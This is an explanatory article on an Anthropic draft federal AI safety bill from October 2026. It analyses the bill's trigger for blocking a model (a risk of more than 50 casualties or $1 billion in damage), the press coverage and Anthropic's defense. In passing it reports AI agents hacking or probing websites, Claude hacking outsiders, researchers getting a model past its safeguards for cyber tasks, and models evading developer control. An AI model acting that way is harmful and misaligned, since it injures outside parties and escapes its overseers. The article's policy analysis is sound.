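# The 50-deaths-or-$1-billion trigger in Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill of October 2026

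## The draft bill and how it became public

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic showed congressional offices a draft federal law that would let the US government block an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The trigger is the risk of such harm, so the common summary that the government could act only after 50 people had died is wrong.

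The text that news reports called a bill was a draft by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and had no sponsor in Congress. Anthropic shared it privately until the news outlet Politico obtained a copy and published a report on 16 October 2026. Politico did not say which lawmakers had received the draft or whether anyone planned to introduce it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

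The draft drew attention largely because Anthropic wrote it. The company has long presented itself as the AI company that will make sacrifices for safety and press for tough regulation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found that the draft fell well short of that standard. Most of the early criticism came from AI safety advocates, who might have been expected to welcome a safety bill from Anthropic.

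### A draft without a sponsor

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. Once introduced, a bill gets a number, goes to a committee and has an official public text that other members can amend and vote on. Before then, anyone can write legislative language, and companies and advocacy groups often do. Lawmakers also circulate discussion drafts to collect objections before they commit to a text. Critics most often compared Anthropic's text with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft in June 2026 to introduction in July.

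No lawmaker had adopted Anthropic's draft, so it was at an earlier stage than either version of the FRONTIER Act. The company could still change the wording freely, and within days of the leak it promised to change part of it.

The draft is less clear evidence of Anthropic's own views. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the text left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that a circulated bill is a request and need not be its author's ideal. But in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he took the request as evidence of the compromise Anthropic would settle for, which he thought unacceptable. His inference about Anthropic's negotiating position seems fair, since the company offered the text to legislators as a starting point, but Anthropic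 has not described the draft that way.

### The June framework

The ideas behind the draft had been public for four months. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's proposals went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. It expected Anthropic to face the familiar accusation that it wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's web page *Policy on the AI Exponential* presented the framework together with a second proposal, on workers and the economy.

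The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the main terms. Governments could stop a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and could impose civil penalties that depended on a developer's global revenue and rose with repeated violations. The framework named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- the development of biological weapons;
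- the discovery of software vulnerabilities on a large scale;
- loss of control over autonomous systems;
- AI that automates its own research and development.

Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation, maintain security programs and issue regular risk reports.

These duties would fall only on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a proxy. Anthropic's framework set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). It also covered only developers that earned more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as meeting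 both tests, with Meta as a possible fifth.

The framework also took a position on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The issue was already contested in Congress. California, New York and Illinois had passed AI safety laws, President Trump had urged Congress to supersede state rules, and Democrats had rejected some proposals that they thought would weaken the state laws. Anthropic said in June that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted a federal law at least as strong as the framework. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) described the condition as a "rigorous" federal law that addressed catastrophic risks. Any preemption was to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate areas such as child safety and consumer protection. Critics later judged the October draft by this commitment.

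Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts than others. The company also had its own interests at stake, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

### From framework to legislative text

In a statement for Anthropic that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino said that federal policymakers then wanted to know what the framework could look like as a bill, so the company put it into legislative language and shared the result with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. Cimino gave no date, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic was offering the text as late as September.

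In June the power to block a model applied to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", while the draft required a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above a stated number of casualties or dollars. Requiring an imminent risk is narrower, since a risk can be significant and still some way off. The trigger, as Politico reported it, also includes only three of the framework's four categories as causes that could justify blocking a model, leaving out AI that automates its own research. The draft did address that risk, and Hashim counts its handling of automated research among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

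Events between June and October affected how people read the draft. Over the summer, the administration used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that officials and company executives reached the decision in a rush of phone calls. The episode worried people in the industry who feared losing access to technology at officials' whim, and it partly explains why Anthropic would want the government to go through a judge before a shutdown. Over the same months, the leading AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked or probed websites and platforms. Those disclosures instead increased support for letting the government intervene sooner.

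On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were also working on an AI safety bill. Gold's sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any text that Anthropic gave to congressional offices that month could therefore influence a bill that was still being negotiated.

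By then, Amodei was asking for more than the draft contained. On 12 September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his view that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if it bought an extra year or two for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend). Cimino later said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

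### What the draft would set up

The draft would give the central role to the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess each frontier developer and its models for dangerous risks. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning one from a cause listed in the bill, would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce.

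To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then have to ask a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia for a blocking order, which would suspend the model's release or use. The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The rest of the draft received less coverage. Frontier developers would have to write safety frameworks, which set out how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. They would also have to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to Commerce. Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic, thought the provisions on company security were good.

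In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure of risk, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the draft would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Hashim expected the bill to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

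### The leak and the days after it

Politico reported on the confidential draft on Friday 16 October, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of Anthropic's efforts. Politico said the draft had not previously been reported. Reuters published a summary the same evening, before Anthropic or the Commerce Department had answered its questions.

There was never serious doubt that Anthropic wrote the draft. A company spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, which Anthropic had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers for months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported the same confirmation that weekend. The spokesperson also called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", a quote repeated in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*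 (2026). Although most news reports of the trigger rely on Politico's single article, the reported figures are about as reliable as leaked figures can be, because the company confirmed the draft and the full text was soon online.

Over the weekend, people outside Congress read the text, and many disliked it. Mowshowitz published a first analysis on Saturday 17 October. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim's article, published on Monday, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. By Tuesday, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) was describing Anthropic as on the defensive.

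On Friday, Anthropic's spokesperson had spoken of policies for Congress to act on, but by Monday Cimino was calling the preemption section "discussion language". Cimino conceded that the section's wording was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Cimino also agreed that other parts of the draft could be better and said it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds, but did not propose new figures.

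Calvin replied on 19 October that Anthropic was still not engaging with the central issue, and he listed nine complaints about the company's recent conduct, the last of which was the draft bill. Amodei answered on X on 21 October 2026. He conceded that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic", but Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that he also listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei took responsibility for three things that Anthropic could have handled better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a public comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

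## What the trigger says

Anthropic built the trigger around the defined term "catastrophic risk". Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers "a foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A risk of more than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies. The definition ends with the words "arising from a single incident".

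To justify a blocking order, officials would have to show a catastrophic risk in this sense, and also that the threat was "imminent" and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, Novara Media reports. The risk would also have to come from one of the three causes listed in the draft. Press reports quote the definition of catastrophic risk almost in full, so the two figures are certain. The exact scope of some other conditions is less certain, because the reports mostly paraphrase the list of causes and do not explain how the draft defines "imminent" or "serious injury", if it does.

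The definition applies to a developer's "development, storage, use or deployment" of a model, so it covers models that the public has never used. A company could create a catastrophic risk by testing a model internally, or by storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where thieves could copy them.

The model also does not have to be the only cause of the harm. If a terrorist group used a model to help design a pathogen, the deaths would count as long as the model's help made a real difference, even if the group did most of the work. The quoted text does not define how much help is "material", but repeating what any textbook contains would probably not be enough.

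### More than 50 people

The casualty part of the trigger counts people who are killed or seriously injured. The most natural reading adds the two groups together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries, a total of 51, would meet the condition. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed no one would also meet it.

The trigger counts serious injuries together with deaths, so the threshold is lower than 50 deaths, possibly much lower, because many disasters seriously injure more people than they kill. An explosion that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would count. Accounts that mention only deaths make the government's power look narrower than it is.

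The text says "more than 50", so the smallest number that meets the condition is 51. Several outlets also got this slightly wrong. TechSpot wrote "more than 50" in one sentence and "50 or more" in another, and Novara Media quoted the text as "more than 50" but summarized it as "at least 50".

### More than $1 billion in damage

The word "or" joins the two thresholds, so meeting either one is enough. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone would qualify. The two kinds of harm are not combined, so an event with 40 casualties and $900 million in damage would not qualify.

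The threshold determines only whether the government can block a model. Cimino wrote, in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, that it "does not absolve companies of liability". TechSpot joked that, on Anthropic's view, causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem". Those figures do fall below the threshold, but the joke works only if someone can forecast a death toll to the nearest person. An official who expected about 49 deaths would usually have to admit a large chance of 51 or more, and the definition covers that chance. The exact cut-off would matter mainly for harms with a fixed maximum, such as an attack on a building where only 30 people work.

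What counts as damage could matter more than the amount. The passage in Novara Media refers to damage to property, whereas most summaries refer only to "damage" or "damages". Much of the cost of a cyberattack often comes from halted production, lost sales and restoring systems, while the machines are undamaged. If an attack closed a large port for several weeks and cost its customers $3 billion, it might fall far short of the $1 billion threshold if a judge counted only physical damage, but might easily exceed it if the judge treated corrupted data or unusable systems as damaged property.

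### A single incident

Bloomberg, Stanciuc and TechSpot all omitted the words "arising from a single incident" from their summaries of the trigger. The phrase could exclude a great deal of harm.

Officials could see a serious pattern of smaller incidents and still have no ground for a blocking order, unless they could also show a risk of one much larger event. For example, criminals might use one model to carry out 200 unconnected cyberattacks, each causing $10 million in damage. The total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each attack would reach only 1% of it. Or a model might help 30 people who had never met to kill two victims each. The deaths would total 60, but no incident would have killed more than two people.

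If the law added up every death, the most widely used models could cross the threshold through popularity alone, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will play a part in some deaths over time. A single-incident rule avoids this, but it also excludes the 200 cyberattacks, even though they all have the same cause and withdrawing the model could stop them.

Whether the trigger was met would depend heavily on how a judge defined an incident. A self-spreading program that damaged thousands of companies in one night would probably count as a single incident. A criminal gang's attacks on 100 hospitals over three months are harder to classify, and could be one incident or 100. If a model escaped its developer's controls and then stole small sums from millions of bank accounts, a judge could treat the escape as the incident and add up the losses, or treat each theft as a separate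 incident.

It is also unclear whether "arising from a single incident" applies to deaths and injuries or only to property damage. The reading that covers both looks stronger. Cimino said that Anthropic took the threshold from California law, which attaches its list of causes to the same phrase. That arrangement makes little sense unless the phrase covers deaths and injuries too. But the phrase comes directly after the words about property, and American courts sometimes apply a limiting phrase only to the words just before it. On that reading, officials could add up deaths and injuries across many incidents, but not property damage.

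### The three causes and the harms they leave out

The harm would have to result from one of the three causes, however many people it threatened.

The first cause is the creation or release of a biological weapon. Stanciuc describes the second as a model escaping its developer's control, while Bloomberg describes it as AI going beyond human control. These descriptions don't always cover the same cases. A model that thieves stole and ran on their own computers, for example, would be outside its developer's control but still under human control.

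The third cause is a cyberattack. Quartz (2026) described the matching category in Anthropic's June framework as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. Reports on the October draft mention no such limit, so an attack on ordinary companies could apparently count if it did enough damage.

Many kinds of harm fall outside these causes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compared the risks that lawmakers have tried to cover in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and its comparison helps to show what the trigger omits:

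- **Other weapons of mass destruction.** CSIS found that all the US bills covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as well as biological ones.
- **Serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control.** All the US bills covered these too. Under the trigger they would count only if the crime were a cyberattack or the model had evaded its developer's controls.
- **Large-scale manipulation and violations of rights**, which the European Union includes among the risks it regulates.
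- **AI that speeds up AI development**, the fourth risk category in Anthropic's own June framework.
- **Ordinary accidents**, in which a model stays within its developer's limits and makes a mistake.
- **Harms that build up across society**, such as discrimination or the loss of jobs.

Anthropic probably meant to limit the first item to biological weapons, since its June framework also named only those. But reports of the three causes rely on Politico's account, and Politico could have shortened a longer list of weapons.

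Accidents may be the most surprising omission. Suppose a model that runs the safety systems of chemical plants has a fault that is about to cause a leak, and engineers expect the leak to kill 300 people, six times the 50-death threshold. The risk is foreseeable and imminent, and it involves a single incident. As the press has described the trigger, the government still could not use it to block this model, because nobody has built a biological weapon or launched a cyberattack, and the model has not evaded anyone's controls.

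Hashim notes that other parts of the draft deal with automated AI research and failures to contain a model, which the trigger omits. Those parts could impose duties on developers even where the government could not obtain a blocking order.

### "Foreseeable" and "imminent"

In American law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if they thought it unlikely. "Material" excludes risks that are too slight or speculative to matter. Together, these words would probably rule out few serious warnings. If a developer's own tests showed that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company would struggle to argue that the virus's release was unforeseeable.

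"Imminent" is a harder condition to meet. It ordinarily means "about to happen", but reports on the draft differ over whether the risk or the harm must be imminent. Bloomberg wrote of a model that would "imminently risk" killing or injuring people, while Novara Media wrote of people at risk of "imminent serious harm or death".

Whether the harm or the risk has to be imminent could decide a case. Suppose a company plans a Monday release of a model that can help design a deadly virus. A group that wants to use it would need eight months to buy equipment and grow the virus. The risk begins on Monday, but the deaths are at least eight months away. The government could block the release if the risk has to be imminent, but not if the harm does.

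Reuters' report on the evaluators' duties is weak evidence for the second reading, because it quotes the phrase "imminent enumerated risk" from the draft, in which "imminent" describes the risk. A judge who considered a shutdown drastic might still prefer the narrower reading.

Existing safety law offers some guidance. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace safety or chemical risks. Under the federal workplace safety law, the secretary of labor can ask a court to stop a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The second condition depends on how long ordinary enforcement would take, not on a fixed number of days.

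A judge who applied the same idea to AI would ask whether anyone could still prevent the harm after the model's release. Once a developer published a model's weights, anyone could copy them and no later order could recall every copy, so the danger would be imminent on the day of publication, even if an attack was months away. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could withdraw access later, and the danger would be harder to call imminent. Cimino's comparison suggests that Anthropic might accept this approach, but the company has not said so.

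### The "only after 50 deaths" reading

Because the definition concerns a risk, the government could seek a blocking order against a model that had never harmed anyone, including one its developer had not yet released.

Past deaths alone would not be enough either. Suppose a model had contributed to 60 deaths and its developer had then fixed the fault. Officials could use the deaths as evidence of what the model could do, but they would still need to show an imminent risk of further harm above the threshold.

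Headlines suggested the mistaken reading more than they stated it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* came closest to stating it, but the full headline added that the deaths or damages had to be "on the line". Someone who read only the first part would have misunderstood the trigger, although the article correctly described a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people. The headline of KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026) mentioned neither risk nor injuries.

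Other headlines kept the idea of risk but omitted or blurred other parts of the trigger. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, described a model "poised to kill" more than 50 people, which leaves out serious injuries and the $1 billion threshold. In the headline of *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Tech Times UK asked whether 50 people could be put at risk before the government could act. Its subheading reported critics' complaint that technology companies could dictate "acceptable body counts", which makes the threshold sound like a permitted number of deaths. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, used "casualties", which correctly includes the injured, though many readers take it to mean deaths.

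Some early coverage described the trigger accurately. On 17 October, the day after the leak, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explained that the figures described how severe a model's risk would have to be. TechSpot's headline on 19 October mentioned both the threat and the serious injuries.

The text does not require any deaths. But if judges read "imminent" strictly and demanded strong proof, officials might find it hard to gather enough evidence to win a case until a similar disaster had already happened somewhere.

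### Severity and probability

The two figures set only how severe the harm must be. A model with a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people exceeds the casualty figure by the same amount as a model with a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Probability matters only through the words "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", and the quoted definition gives no percentage for any of them.

Two hypothetical cases show the effect.

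In **Case A**, forecasters are almost certain that criminals will use a model in a cyberattack on a hospital and that 40 patients will die. They expect no other serious injuries and little property damage, and they see no realistic chance of more than 50 deaths.

**Case B.** Forecasters think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people.

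One way to compare the cases is by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. This is about 40 in Case A (1 × 40) and 100 in Case B (0.001 × 100,000).

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 40 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | About 40 | 100 |
| Above the casualty figure? | No | Yes |
| Effect of "imminent" | None, since the case has already failed | Could decide the outcome |

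The government could not block the model in Case A, even if the attack were certain and due the next morning, because the expected toll is too small to meet the trigger.

The possible death toll in Case B is 2,000 times the casualty figure, so the outcome depends on the other conditions. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths seems large enough to be "material", but whether the harm is "imminent" is more doubtful. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that the harm would probably happen soon, the government would lose, since there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens. It could then block neither model, although one would almost certainly contribute to 40 deaths and the other has a higher expected toll. If the judge took "imminent" to mean that people would be exposed to the danger as soon as the developer released the model, the government could block the model in Case B.

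A limit of 50 expected deaths would also separate these two cases. But if the chance in Case B fell to 1 in 2,500, its expected deaths would drop to 40, the same as in Case A, and that limit would no longer separate them. The casualty figure still would, because only Case B exceeds it. If the chance fell to one in a million, expected deaths would be only 0.1, but Case B would still exceed the casualty figure. A judge could exclude it only by finding that the risk was not material or not imminent.

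Under an expected-deaths rule, the required probability would fall as the possible death toll rose, whereas the trigger would work that way only if judges read its wording to mean that. But an expected-deaths rule would require someone to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100 or more. The trigger doesn't require a numerical estimate, though a judge would still have to decide whether a small chance was large enough.

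Small probabilities also add up across models. If developers released 100 models like the one in Case B, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The trigger applies to one model at a time, so a judge who found the risk too remote in each case would allow all 100 releases.

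## Anthropic's case for the threshold

The closest thing to an official defense of the trigger is a statement Cimino posted on X after the leak. In its one short paragraph on thresholds, as reproduced by Mowshowitz, Cimino wrote that the threshold came from California law, that it did not change companies' liability or the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" thresholds anyway. In a separate paragraph on blocking models, he added that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse.

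The argument about abuse is the strongest of these. Anthropic had a particular reason to make it, because in June 2026 the government, without going to court, had forced the company to withdraw its two newest models.

### The figures from California

Cimino wrote that Anthropic took the threshold "directly from existing standards in California law". Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the threshold's language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks.

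Anthropic began borrowing from SB 53 before the draft bill. Its June framework defined catastrophic risk as a risk of "significant death, injury, or damage" and gave no figures, but a footnote recommended a definition in line with SB 53, which already used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Cimino did not explain why a California number would suit a federal law, but there are plausible reasons to reuse it. California's legislature had already debated and passed the definition, and the largest developers already have to assess their models against it. A different federal figure would leave them with two definitions of catastrophe and give Congress another number to argue over.

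The precedent is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 uses the definition for a different purpose. An overly high threshold in a disclosure law lets companies leave some serious risks out of their reports, but in a blocking law it prevents the government from using that law to stop a model that poses those risks.

The word "imminent" also did not come from California's definition. The framework's version, which follows SB 53, requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. Anthropic did say in the framework that if a catastrophic risk was imminent, an agency might impose temporary restrictions before a court ruled, or the court might hear the case sooner. The October draft required officials to show an imminent threat before they could block a model at all.

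The framework also listed grounds for action that required no estimate of casualties. An agency might step in if a developer had not published its required reports, or if its evaluator lacked independence, time or access. One possible remedy was a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. Anthropic offered these as options for lawmakers without recommending any of them, so it did not break a promise by leaving them out of the draft's trigger, but the trigger is a narrow version of what the company had described in June.

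### Liability for smaller harms

Cimino's second point was that the draft preserved state common law on liability, the rules judges have developed on when a company must pay for harm it causes. If a model contributes to ten deaths, the families can sue its developer whether or not the government could have blocked the model. In the framework, Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity, or even a presumption that it was not liable.

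The best reason for a high threshold is probably that courts can deal with most harms afterwards. They can work out who was at fault and make the company pay, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful. That works badly for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the framework's risk categories because the harm would be severe and difficult to reverse. On this view, the government needs the power to stop a model in advance mainly for such disasters.

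Relying on liability is a problem for harms just below the threshold. A court can award money for 40 deaths but can't reverse them, so officials who saw them coming would have a good reason to act first. Amodei does not think liability is sufficient either. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he called for regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules.

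### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from reaching other countries. This order barred Anthropic from giving the models to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that evening.

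The order was a surprise partly because President Trump had just signed an executive order on AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Critics said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that its guardrails should have prevented, raising concern that attackers could do the same. Anthropic answered that other models already available could perform these tasks and that cyber defenders did so routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

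According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official said anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a similar account, in which the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Officials disclosed no specific threat, which makes it hard to judge between the two versions. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so the public had only Anthropic's description.

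The government then reversed itself in stages. On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". It revoked the whole directive on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described "recurring flip-flopping". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the episode had helped turn a supposedly voluntary model-review scheme into "de facto licensing".

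Even then, Anthropic said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

### A guard against abuse

Anthropic was already worried about abuse before the shutdown made that worry easy to understand. Its framework, published on 10 June, two days before the directive, included a section on "safeguards against overreach". One option would require the agency to sue to get any remedy. Another would let it act only on a fixed list of violations, not on its own view of the risk. A third would require it to treat all developers alike and not favor or punish any of them for reasons unrelated to their models' risks.

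The last safeguard addresses a problem Anthropic had already faced. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused the department's terms for using Claude. Techdirt reported in August that a federal court in California had found the designation to be unlawful retaliation that violated the First Amendment and Anthropic's right to due process. That experience gives Anthropic good reason to want a judge to check officials who can shut down its products.

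A fixed figure could serve the same purpose, although Cimino did not make this argument. Officials who wanted to punish a company could easily assert a "significant risk". They would find it harder to invent a believable account of how a particular model could kill or injure more than 50 people through one of three named causes, and to defend that account before a judge.

Still, the draft might not have prevented the June shutdown. It would bar every federal department except Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce issued the June directive. Cimino wrote that the new power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If that is correct, Commerce could presumably avoid the judge by issuing another directive. Hashim reads the draft as more restrictive and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today.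 If Hashim is right, the draft would protect better against abuse, but Cimino would be wrong that the government would keep its other tools.

### Anthropic's record on acting before harm

Anthropic has become much more willing to let officials act before anyone has been hurt. In July 2024, California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked them to narrow the bill's "pre-harm enforcement", meaning legal action against a company whose model had not yet caused any damage. It wanted the state to rely mostly on liability. Each company would write its own safety plan, and if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider how good the plan had been. Anthropic argued that best practices were still too unsettled for the state to prescribe.

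Legislators accepted part of this. The amended bill allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had therefore helped shape a compromise that let officials step in over a threat only if it was imminent, two years before its own draft.

Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in cautious support of the amended bill. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he thought the burdens that still concerned him were "likely to be manageable" if officials were judicious. He also urged the state to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the law for unrelated goals. He was therefore concerned about officials misusing AI safety powers before Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration. OpenAI, Meta and the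 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gave California no power to block a model. It wrote then that the law would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would impose monetary penalties on companies that broke their published commitments. In 2026, it opposed Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some of the worst AI disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is consistent with its 2024 position, since liability cannot deter a company that the law has already shielded from it.

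Amodei described this history in a long post on X in early December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, translates the full post into Chinese. He wrote that all the large AI companies detested SB 1047, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was at least neutral toward it. By his account, he spent weeks on a compromise, drafted several alternative structures for the bill, and believed he had nearly softened the industry's opposition. He said SB 53's author later had to make concessions for the same reason, even though Anthropic had contributed a stronger draft.

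If that is right, the law from which Anthropic took its threshold was a bargain with the industry. Amodei did not say whether the figures were part of the bargain, but Mowshowitz regards such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and companies, which wanted them higher. The California figures are therefore better evidence of what legislators could pass in 2025 than of how great the potential harm should be before the government may block a model.

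By June 2026 Anthropic thought the technology and the politics had moved far enough for a law that could stop a release. Amodei said the company was the first large AI company to take this position, and that nobody had pressed it to. The October trigger falls between Anthropic's early preference for liability and the broader power Amodei described a few weeks later.

### Amodei's statements in November and December

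*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under Amodei's new standard for blocking a model, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government should be able to stop both commercial releases and internal training or use that "present an unacceptable risk to the public".

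In that passage, Amodei did not mention 50 people or $1 billion, or say that the risk must be imminent. He did keep the safeguard, writing that decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret judgments.

An "unacceptable risk" standard could cover many harms that the trigger leaves out, but it would also give officials much more room to decide what counts. Cimino had defended the draft partly as a protection against abuse. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would give the government the power anyway, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work is worse. A casualty figure would also require judgment, since someone would have to estimate how many people a model might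 harm.

Another of Amodei's proposals has no harm threshold. It would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, even if nobody had identified a way for the model to hurt anyone. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic wanted the state to wait, in most cases, until a catastrophe had happened.

Amodei wrote in his December post about the leaked draft that he had told his staff to put the framework into legislative language to show that the company was serious. He said he had not meant the result as a complete scheme, or even as an opening position in negotiations over what AI safety law should look like in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the company's first response to the leak, when a spokesperson called the draft's contents sensible policies for Congress to act on.

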